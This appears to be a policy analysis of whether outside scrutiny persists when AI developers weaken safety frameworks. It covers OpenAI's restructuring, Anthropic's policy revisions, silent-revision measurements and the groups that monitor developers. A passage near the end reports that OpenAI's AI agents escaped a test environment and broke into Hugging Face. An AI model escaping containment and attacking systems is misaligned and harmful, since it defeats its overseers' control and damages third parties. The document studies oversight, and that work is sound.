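Boycotts that fail can still have slower effects. Kellogg Insight reports that the share of companies with a social responsibility committee rose from about 13 to 28 per cent between 1993 and 2009, an increase the researchers linked to activism. Such a committee could give later critics a contact inside the company, but it could also let the company look responsive without changing much.

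### What carries over to AI safety policies

WhatsApp, Reddit and Unity made changes that their customers could see. WhatsApp asked people to accept new terms, Reddit users lost their third-party apps, and game studios using Unity faced a new fee. But customers see no effect from a loosened safety framework until the developer releases a model that the old policy would have held back, and most of them would probably welcome the model.

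Leaving also works best when customers have a better alternative. People who distrusted WhatsApp could install Signal in a minute. A company that wanted to leave an AI developer over a weakened safety policy would need a competitor with a stricter policy and a good enough model. If competitors use each loosening as an excuse for their own, as GovAI feared after Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, there may be no stricter competitor to switch to.

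Critics of a safety policy also have no direct equivalent of Reddit moderators' power to close forums. The outsiders with the most similar power may be the organisations that test models for developers, which could refuse to continue. A refusal would be awkward for a developer that wants independent approval, but the developer could look for other testers or release the model without them.

The Indian case against WhatsApp depended on a legal argument that may not apply to safety frameworks. The Competition Commission acted because a dominant company had forced its users to accept new conditions. A safety framework sets rules for the developer rather than its customers, so critics would need a different law. California and the European Union have rules on advanced AI, and regulators there may be able to question a weakened policy that breaks them. They would have little reason to stay involved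 if the change were legal.

A late concession also does less good when the change affects safety. Unity cancelled its fee after a year, which still spared studios from paying it on future games. But an AI developer that restores a safety test a year after dropping it may already have released a model without the test. Critics therefore need to win a concession before the change takes effect or soon after.

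The early concessions suggest that a short notice period could be enough when objectors are ready. WhatsApp postponed its policy on day 9 and Unity narrowed its fee by day 18, both within 30 days. Reddit's moderators took at least six weeks to reach the peak of their protest, and a 30-day period would have ended before they began closing forums on 12 June. Critics of a safety policy may be more like the moderators than WhatsApp's users, because they have to organise a small group and can't rely on millions of people reacting separately.

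## What keeps scrutiny going after the headlines stop?

Downs proposed that organisations founded during public alarm about a problem keep some attention on it after the public loses interest, but he supported this only with examples. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his ideas using the *United States Government Manual*, an official handbook that records changes to federal organisations.

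They coded all 2,071 changes from March 1933 to July 1982 as initiations, terminations or successions. An initiation creates an organisation, a termination abolishes one without replacing it, and a succession replaces one with another that deals with similar problems or people. They counted the changes by decade in each policy area, such as defence, health or energy. They preferred this measure to budgets because budgets can grow without any politician taking an interest, for example when more people qualify for a benefit.

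Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade of organisational activity. Peters and Hogwood compared these peaks with public concern, using 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. The polls covered 12 of the policy areas. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven areas, in the next decade in four, and earlier only in social welfare. With five decades to choose from, chance alone would produce two or three same-decade matches. But a war or an energy crisis can alarm the public and lead to new agencies at the same time, so the matches don't show that public concern created the agencies.

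Peters and Hogwood also found support for Downs's claim that problems get more attention after the peak than before it. In the five policy areas they named, organisational activity was on average 66 per cent higher after the peak decade. Housing was an exception, with 16 changes in the 1930s, a peak in the 1940s, and an average of 16 per decade afterwards. Much of the later activity was succession, meaning the rebuilding of what already existed. In agriculture, a third of the changes in the 1930s were initiations, while 82 per cent of those in the 1940s were successions.

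Decades are far too coarse to show what happens in a 30-day notice period, so the study is more useful for explaining why the second argument about a problem differs from the first. By then the government has an agency with its own staff, and the people the agency serves often have a right to be consulted. Those people can object without anyone having to alarm the public again.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

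An organisation that is still running after press coverage ends can still miss a policy change. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways Congress can check on federal agencies. In police-patrol oversight, Congress regularly inspects agencies' work on its own initiative. In fire-alarm oversight, it relies on procedures that let affected people and groups complain, and investigates when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are often more efficient, so a Congress that rarely inspects agencies is not necessarily neglecting them.

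Police-patrol oversight needs staff, money, access to information and a schedule. It works even if nobody complains, but it can miss what happens between inspections. Fire-alarm oversight takes little effort from the official until the alarm goes off, but somebody has to notice the harm, care enough to complain and know where to send the complaint, and an official has to respond. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that such procedures reduce the need for individual legislators to intervene but don't remove it. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) suggest that one reason legislators intervene is that oversight can make them look good to interest groups and voters. They add that congressional committees spend considerable resources on monitoring.

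Oversight that relies on complaints from the people affected is poorly suited to a loosened AI safety framework, because few of them would notice a harm or want to complain. Others have to raise concerns on their behalf.

Together, the two methods suggest four conditions under which scrutiny could last until an effective date:

- A paid organisation follows the matter, so that objecting doesn't depend on anyone's spare time.
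- A fixed date or a formal proceeding gives people a reason to come back to it.
- An official has the legal power to stop or alter the change.
- Some of the objectors have a personal stake, such as a job, money or past work on the project.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's change of corporate structure is a good test of these conditions because the dispute over it lasted more than a year and ended in written terms. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a commercial subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled.

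Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may have started earlier. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he described a year-and-a-half investigation, which would date its start to the spring of 2024.

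OpenAI announced the details on 27 December 2024. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, would run the business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

Opponents of the plan included Elon Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and sued it in 2024, as well as former OpenAI employees and a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI. In April 2025 a campaign called Not For Private Gain sent the two attorneys general an open letter against the plan. The main account from the objectors' side is the campaign's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, signed it with Tyler Whitmer and Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI.

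On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced a new plan under which the nonprofit would keep control. Not For Private Gain sent a second letter a week later, because the new plan still removed the caps on investors' profits. On 15 May OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta to answer a petition against the restructuring, arguing that it was complying with the law and that many of the petition's arguments would fail if the facts were presented fairly.

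OpenAI gave formal notice of the deal on 10 and 13 October, signed an agreement with Bonta's office on 27 October, and completed the restructuring the next day. The formal notice period lasted only about two and a half weeks, but by then both states had been examining the plan for at least a year.

All four conditions were present. The advocacy groups and the two states had paid staff on the case, and Jennings also hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. Objectors could write to the attorneys general during their reviews. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is everyone, and California's supervises charities with assets in the state. OpenAI had reason to satisfy both because half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on the restructuring. The former employees and Musk had personal reasons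 to object.

OpenAI changed its plan 129 days after the December announcement. In the WhatsApp and Unity disputes, the early concessions came within three weeks, while customers were still angry. Based on the decay curves, an announcement with no further news would have kept well under 1 per cent of its initial public attention by day 129. A notice period of 30 or even 90 days would have ended before the main concession.

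### What the objectors gained

Not For Private Gain compared the result both with the old structure and with the plan of December 2024:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Only a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and can block safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
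| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes, through the nonprofit | Almost none | Yes, over the nonprofit's powers and 20 agreed terms |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Yes | No | No, beyond its safety powers |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

The nonprofit's stake rose from a reported $30 billion to about $130 billion, but part of the increase came from OpenAI's growing value. A stake of 9 to 19 per cent would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion at the October valuation, so the better terms account for $35 billion to $85 billion of the increase. The nonprofit also lost its claim to profits above the caps. Outsiders cannot tell whether the new stake makes up for that loss, because OpenAI has not disclosed enough about either.

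The largest gain for safety was probably that the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so it could still block a release if OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, but almost all of the nonprofit's other directors sat on both boards, so they were supposed to supervise themselves. The memorandum also refers to a September 2024 document for the committee's authorities, and Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not published it. Experts and advocates told CalMatters, in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), that the for-profit company could still end up in charge in numerous ways.

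Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The objectors won a great deal relative to that plan, but the result was still worse for them than the structure OpenAI already had. A company that opens with an extreme proposal can make a smaller loss look like a victory for its critics, and critics of a loosened safety policy could face the same problem.

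It is hard to say how much of this the campaigners caused. Jennings opened her review six months before the April letter, and her office says she and Bonta prompted the May change. Not For Private Gain mentions a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk, so the company may have wanted part of what it conceded. The letters probably did more to shape the details of the terms than to get the states involved. Catherine Bracy appears to disagree, judging by the title of her article, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026).

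### After the deal

The day after OpenAI completed its restructuring, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, dismissed the attorneys general's agreement as hastily arranged and promised to continue the lawsuit, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025).

Musk had the money to sue OpenAI and a personal stake in the case, since he had co-founded the company and now owned a competitor. He still lost in May 2026, when a jury unanimously found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk argued that he had only understood the full change in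 2023, and he said he would appeal. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* also describes the judge as reluctant to undo the work of public officials, so the attorneys general's agreement may have made a private challenge harder.

Objections can also fail because they start too late. Musk was still fighting six months after completion, but he lost because he had started after a legal deadline. A public notice of a loosened policy could cause a similar problem for late objectors, because the company could argue that they had known about the change since the day it was announced.

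Other critics kept checking OpenAI against the agreement. A year on, *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) judged that the company had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control. The nonprofit had just appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board, about six weeks before a deadline in the agreement. His appointment raised the number of directors who served only on the nonprofit's board to two out of 11. Written terms with dates made this kind of checking possible. However, the report card overstates one term by claiming that the agreement requires the nonprofit to staff and resource the safety committee properly. The signed text only requires the company to provide services and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission.

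California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also stayed involved. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The suit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so he could probably have brought it without the restructuring agreement.

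The lawsuit also shows how much regular inspection depends on the company's cooperation. In the agreement, OpenAI had promised to make senior staff available to Bonta's office every quarter and to provide timely information about its operations. But the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI answered Bonta's subpoenas about the incidents with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed this in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), saying the company had engaged constructively with his office and had published detailed reports.

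### A campaign with a date but no official

Reddit's moderators in 2023 had some of the same advantages as OpenAI's critics. They knew when the change would take effect and had a personal stake in the forums they ran. But they were volunteers, and no official was reviewing Reddit's decision. Their protest had dwindled before the charges for data access began.

Two conditions were missing at Reddit, so the case can't show which of them mattered more. A comparison with two other disputes helps a little:

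| Dispute | Paid organisation | Date or proceeding | Official who could stop the change in advance | Personal stake | Scrutiny on the effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring | Advocacy groups and two state offices | Two state reviews | Two attorneys general | Former staff and Musk | Strong |
| Net neutrality repeal | Companies and state offices | Lawsuits and a Senate vote | None acting alone, since both houses of Congress had to agree | Internet companies | Strong |
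| WhatsApp's terms | Regulators | Deadline of 15 May 2021 | Regulators in Germany tried | Users | Regulators active, users mostly not |
| Reddit's charges | None | Deadline of 1 July 2023 | None | Moderators and app developers | Some users left, few forums closed |

Where organisations with paid staff had taken up the dispute, somebody was still objecting on the effective date. Those objections did not guarantee a change. The net neutrality repeal still took effect because the agency wanted it and the courts ruled only later. In these four cases, only OpenAI rewrote its plan before the effective date, and only OpenAI needed officials' agreement to go ahead safely.

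An official isn't always necessary. Unity's customers got a narrower fee 10 days after the announcement, but they were paying the company and could take their next game elsewhere. People who worry about a weaker safety test usually lack that leverage over a developer. For them, an official who can stop the change is probably the most important of the four conditions and the hardest to get.

### Notice to an official

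The California agreement also requires OpenAI's nonprofit to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to certain changes, such as a change to the company's mission, a change of control, or the loss of the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors.

The wording would prevent some tactics companies use to bury news. If OpenAI sends a notice after 5 p.m. or on a weekend or holiday, it counts as filed on the next business day. A notice that leaves out required information doesn't count as filed, so the company can't use up the notice period with a vague one. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change, and the nonprofit has to pay their reasonable costs.

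Going by the decay curves, only notice periods longer than 21 days would be worrying. Twenty-one days may be enough for an office that already knows the company and has experts available. It would be less useful to campaigners, because the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to tell the public.

OpenAI has to warn the attorney general before making material changes to the safety committee's authority, though there is no minimum notice period. The list of changes that require advance notice doesn't include the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could raise a risk threshold or drop a test without telling him beforehand. He might first hear about it at the next quarterly meeting.

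## What happened to scrutiny of AI safety policies that were weakened?

When OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety frameworks, critics could object only after the new rules took effect, when they had less hope of changing them. How long they kept objecting is still the most direct evidence of whether scrutiny of an AI safety policy lasts.

Nobody seems to have counted articles about these changes month by month, as researchers have counted page views after air crashes. The dates of individual pieces give a rough picture:

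| Policy change | In force | First outside analysis | Latest outside analysis or criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | Unclear | September 2026, after 17 months |
| Anthropic 2.2, weaker security against insiders | 14 May 2025 | 23 May 2025, day 9 | April 2026, after more than 10 months |
| Anthropic 3.0, no commitment to pause | 24 February 2026 | By 28 February 2026, day 4 | October 2026, after eight months |
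| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | September 2026, version 3.1 only | September 2026 |

### OpenAI's framework of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the December 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework. The new version moved persuasion risks out of the framework and allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

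OpenAI included the clause about competitors in a list of 12 changes published with the new text, but left out other changes that loosened its commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared the two versions commitment by commitment and counted 42 material changes, meaning changes to what a commitment covers, when it applies, who must act or how strongly it binds. Thirty of them weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, two strengthened one, and ten were additions. OpenAI's list omitted ten of the 42 changes and gave only the general subject of another 14.

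One omission was a footnote about models that OpenAI derives from an existing model, for example by further training or compression. If the existing model is below the framework's High danger threshold, the derived model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. OpenAI had also promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but the new version has only an optional clause about third-party evaluation.

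Zhu's paper appeared in September 2026, which shows that readers can still find fault with a policy 17 months after it changes. By then, however, OpenAI had announced that it was replacing the whole document.

### Anthropic's security change of May 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy weakened the security standard for ASL-3, the AI Safety Level that applies mainly to models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's security no longer had to withstand theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights, whom the company classed as sophisticated insiders. Greenblatt worried that outsiders didn't know how many employees had this access, and that hackers often break in through an employee's account. Anthropic considered the revision minor, so it had little reason to justify it at length.

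Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, so an attentive reader could see what had changed. The argument on the Effective Altruism Forum began on day 9 and was mostly over by day 12.

After that, critics seem to have cited the change mainly as an example from Anthropic's record, and nobody seems to have been campaigning to reverse it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that Anthropic's requirements had changed somewhat "when inconvenient". He also thought it better to break a commitment openly than to change the policy silently right before a release. He didn't name a version, but his description fits the May 2025 change.

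### Anthropic's version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable. In a GovAI blog post, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund took that commitment to imply that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet the standard. Version 3.0 also turned some measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including protecting model weights against theft by governments.

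One trigger became harder to reach. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The new threshold is a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. At that point, Anthropic now only recommends that developers make a strong argument about the risks. It kept its existing safeguards, added regular Risk Reports, and promised to try to match competitors' better safeguards where the cost is similar.

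Anthropic said it had hoped its thresholds would produce clear evidence of danger and persuade others to act. But its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Governments had moved slowly, and Anthropic thought one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone.

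General coverage probably peaked within days. Before the end of February, Semafor had published *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, had published *The end of voluntary pauses*. The Wall Street Journal's headline was *Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments*, and Mowshowitz reports that almost all mainstream coverage described the company as abandoning or walking back its core promises. Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the US Department of War that month, which may have drawn attention away from the policy or toward it.

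Detailed analysis took longer. Williams and Freund had published their GovAI post by 17 March, when they updated it to mention the promise to match competitors. Mowshowitz posted on 1 April, 36 days after the change, and planned a second post on the details for 3 April. If Anthropic had given 30 days' notice from 24 February, the policy would have taken effect on 26 March, after the GovAI post but before either of Mowshowitz's, though he might have written faster with a deadline.

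Williams and Freund also suggested changes that Anthropic could have made without giving up the rewrite, such as promising a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or requiring the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability. A comment period would be most useful for proposals like these, which a company has little reason to adopt a month after publishing a finished text.

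Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but it became more positive after they studied the policy. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors went ahead without similar safeguards. They also valued the Risk Reports. Their view changed within three weeks, so critics could also be persuaded, and stop objecting, during a 30-day notice period.

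### Broken promises

Few critics of version 3.0 seem to have wanted the old policy back. According to Mowshowitz, essentially no one argued that Anthropic should keep its commitments purely because it had made them, even if that led to a senseless pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy obviously unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objected that the company had broken a promise and should be held accountable. He recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

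Anthropic couldn't have answered this complaint by amending a clause, but notice would have helped by letting the company admit that it was about to break a commitment. Mowshowitz gave it some credit for doing nearly that, because it dropped the promise before it would have had to pause.

Distrust of this kind can last for years. Ruben Bloom, another critic, still remembered Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. When the company later advanced it, people cited the Responsible Scaling Policy to him as the new reason to worry less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had any confidence in the policy.

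Yudkowsky's reaction suggests another reason objections might decline. Some critics may still care and still disagree, but expect so little of a company that protesting hardly seems worthwhile the next time it weakens a policy. A developer that breaks several promises could then face less criticism each time. Criticism could also grow, since each broken promise adds to the list critics can publish.

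### Nathan Calvin's list

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, who had also campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, published a list of nine complaints about Anthropic. A draft bill that the company had shared with Congress had leaked, and he objected that it would override significant parts of state law on AI. Version 3.0 was the fifth complaint on the list.

thezvi reproduces a long reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He welcomed the scrutiny and thought something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism almost every day. By Mowshowitz's summary, he agreed that Anthropic could have handled three matters better. These were the draft bill, a letter to Congress about its models' hacking incidents, and a remark that nobody can do safety from second place. He defended version 3.0 as necessary for flexibility. He also listed costly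 steps that Anthropic had taken for safety, such as holding back its Mythos models from general release between February and June.

The exchange is evidence for both sides. Eight months after the change, Calvin, a professional campaigner, was still criticizing the company for it, and the chief executive replied. His criticism would easily have outlasted a 30-day or 90-day notice period.

But it took a new dispute to prompt the list, and version 3.0 was only one item on it. Amodei made concessions only on more recent matters. Old objections may help critics argue in a new dispute that a company can't be trusted, but may not give them much chance of reversing the old decision.

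### The smaller revisions of 2026

Anthropic put four more versions of its policy into effect between April and July 2026. Zhu's paper seems to be the only outside analysis of any of them. It covers only version 3.1 and came about five months after the change.

Zhu found five material changes among the 61 commitments in version 3.1. The redline showed all five, but Anthropic's written summaries left out one and named only the general subject of another. For two of the five, even the redline didn't make clear whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. Zhu assumed that the redlines for versions 3.2 to 3.4 were equally complete and didn't trace those changes.

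Outsiders may have ignored these revisions because they were harmless. That is plausible for version 3.1 but less so for July's version 3.4, which arguably narrowed the threshold for automated AI research, a subject that greatly worries specialists. Keeping up may instead have been too much work, since the first of the year's five versions had taken Mowshowitz five weeks.

The response to version 3.0 was very different. A company that drops a famous promise in one revision can expect months of objections, while four small revisions may draw almost none. A developer could exploit this by loosening its policy in small steps, though nothing suggests that Anthropic did. A notice rule would need some way to account for the combined effect of such steps, for instance by requiring each announcement to compare the new text with the version from a year earlier.

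### What a company's own summary leaves out

Critics can object to a change only if they can find it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies. Two of them, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks during the work, and some of the revisions made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. Stelling and colleagues concluded that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders can hardly tell whether a company is adapting to new knowledge or weakening its commitments. They thought this might matter most for changes made close to an important decision about releasing a model.

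They also cautioned that a company can strengthen its practice while simplifying its public text, or weaken its practice while making the text more detailed. Someone who reads only the text can't tell which has happened, so some objections during a notice period would probably be mistaken. The developer could use that time to correct the mistakes.

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once referred to substantial acceleration over the rates of 2020 to 2024, such as a doubling. In the next version, the company dropped the example and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". Its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and published no account of the changes in that or any other revision.

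Zhu set out to measure how common this is. The measure, which Zhu calls the silent revision rate, is the share of material changes that a reader can't identify from the company's own account of a revision:

- lenient rate = changes the account misses completely ÷ all material changes
- strict rate = (changes it misses + changes it describes only by general subject) ÷ all material changes

For eight revisions, the companies gave some account of the changes but no redline. Of the 392 material changes in these revisions, the companies omitted 118 and gave only the general subject of 134. The share of silent changes is 30 per cent (118/392) under the lenient measure, which counts only the omitted changes, and 64 per cent (252/392) under the strict measure, which counts both groups. Under the strict measure, 70 per cent of the weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthenings.

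The largest revision was Anthropic's version 3.0, which also came without a redline. Of its 86 material changes, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one and 26 were new. Anthropic explained at length why it was giving up the commitment to pause. It did not mention 27 of the changes, including the end of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it gave only the subject of 31 others. The public argument about version 3.0 was therefore mostly about the part Anthropic had chosen to explain.

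These figures depend on many judgements. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models for the first round of coding and for the checks, including on Anthropic's own policies, and nobody else coded the changes by hand. Two models that coded a sample from scratch agreed fairly poorly with Zhu on which changes the companies had announced, though their overall rates were similar. The strict rate falls to 49 per cent if the unit is a whole section instead of a single commitment. Zhu points out that silence doesn't prove concealment, since people writing a summary may describe the themes they had in mind.

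Even the lenient rate is a problem for a notice period, because the period starts when the developer announces the change. If the announcement omits a clause, the whole period can pass before anyone looks at that clause. California's agreement with OpenAI addresses this problem by treating an incomplete notice as if the company had never filed it.

Existing laws don't solve this. California requires companies to justify a material change within 30 days, and the European Union's code of practice asks for a change log that explains how and why a framework changed, but companies can satisfy both with a general description. The strict silent rate was 60 per cent for three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026 and 67 per cent for five afterwards. That is too few revisions to show a trend, but there is no sign of improvement. Zhu recommends that developers list every material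 change and its direction. If they published that list and a redline on the first day, critics could spend a notice period judging the changes instead of searching for them.

### Who is still reading

The people who read these texts as part of their continuing work could probably sit around one table. The main ones, with the latest work that shows they were still active, are:

| Standing watcher | What they do | Latest known activity |
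|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests models and compares developers' frameworks | November 2026, assessing OpenAI from inside |
| GovAI | Studies AI governance, including frameworks | March 2026, analysis of version 3.0 |
| The Midas Project | Logs edits to AI companies' policies | September 2026, log online |
| Encode AI | Campaigns on AI policy | October 2026, Calvin's list |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Reads and criticises policies in his newsletter | November 2026 |
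| AI Lab Watch | Graded developers on safety | Unclear |

METR and The Midas Project are nonprofits, so their funders also have to stay interested. Mowshowitz works alone, so ordinary events can delay his work. He had planned to publish a post on OpenAI's outside assessors on 23 November 2026, but he was travelling and it came out later. If only two or three people are likely to read a change closely, a holiday or an illness can use up much of a 30-day notice period.

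Software makes it easier to detect changes to policies. The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower records edits to companies' policy pages, including unannounced ones. Zhu keeps copies of 43 framework texts and a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The collection shows nine cases in which a company replaced a file without changing its version number, and two of those replacements were material.

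Language models can also help compare old and new policies. When OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, Mowshowitz worked from a marked comparison of the two texts. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* he writes that, according to Claude Opus, one demoted rule made no practical difference, though he was still sad to see it go. Tools like these should shorten the time it takes to find changes, but somebody must still decide that a change matters and persuade others to care. Mowshowitz called the post highly optional for most readers.

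Some groups that scrutinize AI companies now work more closely with them. In November 2026, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire became embedded assessors at OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo's staff learned from OpenAI employees, Apollo can disclose the refusal, but it can publish the information only if it can establish it independently. These groups will know far more than an outside reader about whether a changed safeguard matters. They will also have a relationship with OpenAI to protect, and their assessments cover models and safeguards, so tracking policy changes may not be part of their work.

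### A rewrite without a date

The nearest thing to advance notice of a changed safety framework came on 18 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI pointed to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence about Astra, a model it had not yet released, which seemed likely to reach the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

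OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a draft, set an effective date or invited comments, so its announcement lacked most of what critics would need from a notice period. It is also unclear whether the new text will be looser. OpenAI announced stricter safeguards the same day, including monitoring that adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. But the company was rewriting the document as its models approached or crossed the thresholds in it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Greenblatt objected to Anthropic's change in May 2025 partly because of similar timing.

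OpenAI went on using the old framework. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, it judged Astra to be its first model at the Critical level under the existing rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes current practice, including a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. By 1 December, 105 days after the announcement, OpenAI did not appear to have published the new framework.

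Few people seem to be following the rewrite. Most coverage came when OpenAI announced it, during a dispute over whether the company had disbanded its preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that it had done so in July, but OpenAI insisted that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). No outside group seems to be asking publicly when the new text will appear.

Critics kept much better track of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November, 65 days later, and researchers immediately compared the terms with the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public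 Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen the arrangement.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed but thought it plainly fell short of Altman's promise. Specialists therefore still remembered the commitment after more than two months, longer than many proposed notice periods. Altman had described a specific kind of access that they could check, and OpenAI brought the subject back by announcing the result. There is no such standard for judging the promised rewrite, and nobody knows when it will return to the news.

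The pledge also came after the attack on Hugging Face had made catastrophic risks from AI a subject of wide public interest, when companies were making news about safety almost every week. On 30 November, for example, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). This climate probably contributed to the interest in Calvin's list and in the assessors' terms. By contrast, the small revisions Anthropic made between April and early July, before the attack, drew hardly any comment. The scrutiny seen in autumn 2026 therefore probably overstates what a developer would face in a quieter year.

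OpenAI's November proposal may indicate what the rewritten framework will contain. The company wants the first industry-wide limit to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. Critics could already ask OpenAI, before a draft appears, whether it will keep the footnote on derived models and the clause that lets it adjust safeguards when a competitor does without them. Unless OpenAI publishes a draft first, they will probably get the answers only once the new framework is in force.

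## Would employees still object when the change takes effect?

OpenAI's staff will probably learn what the rewritten framework contains before any outside critic does, because some of them are writing it. Employees who run safety tests also see a weakened policy take effect. Suppose a developer announces that in 30 days it will stop testing new models for a certain hacking ability. Most reporters will have moved on by day 30, but the employee who runs the test will see that it isn't scheduled for the next model. The change affects her daily work, much as Reddit's charges affected people whose apps stopped working.

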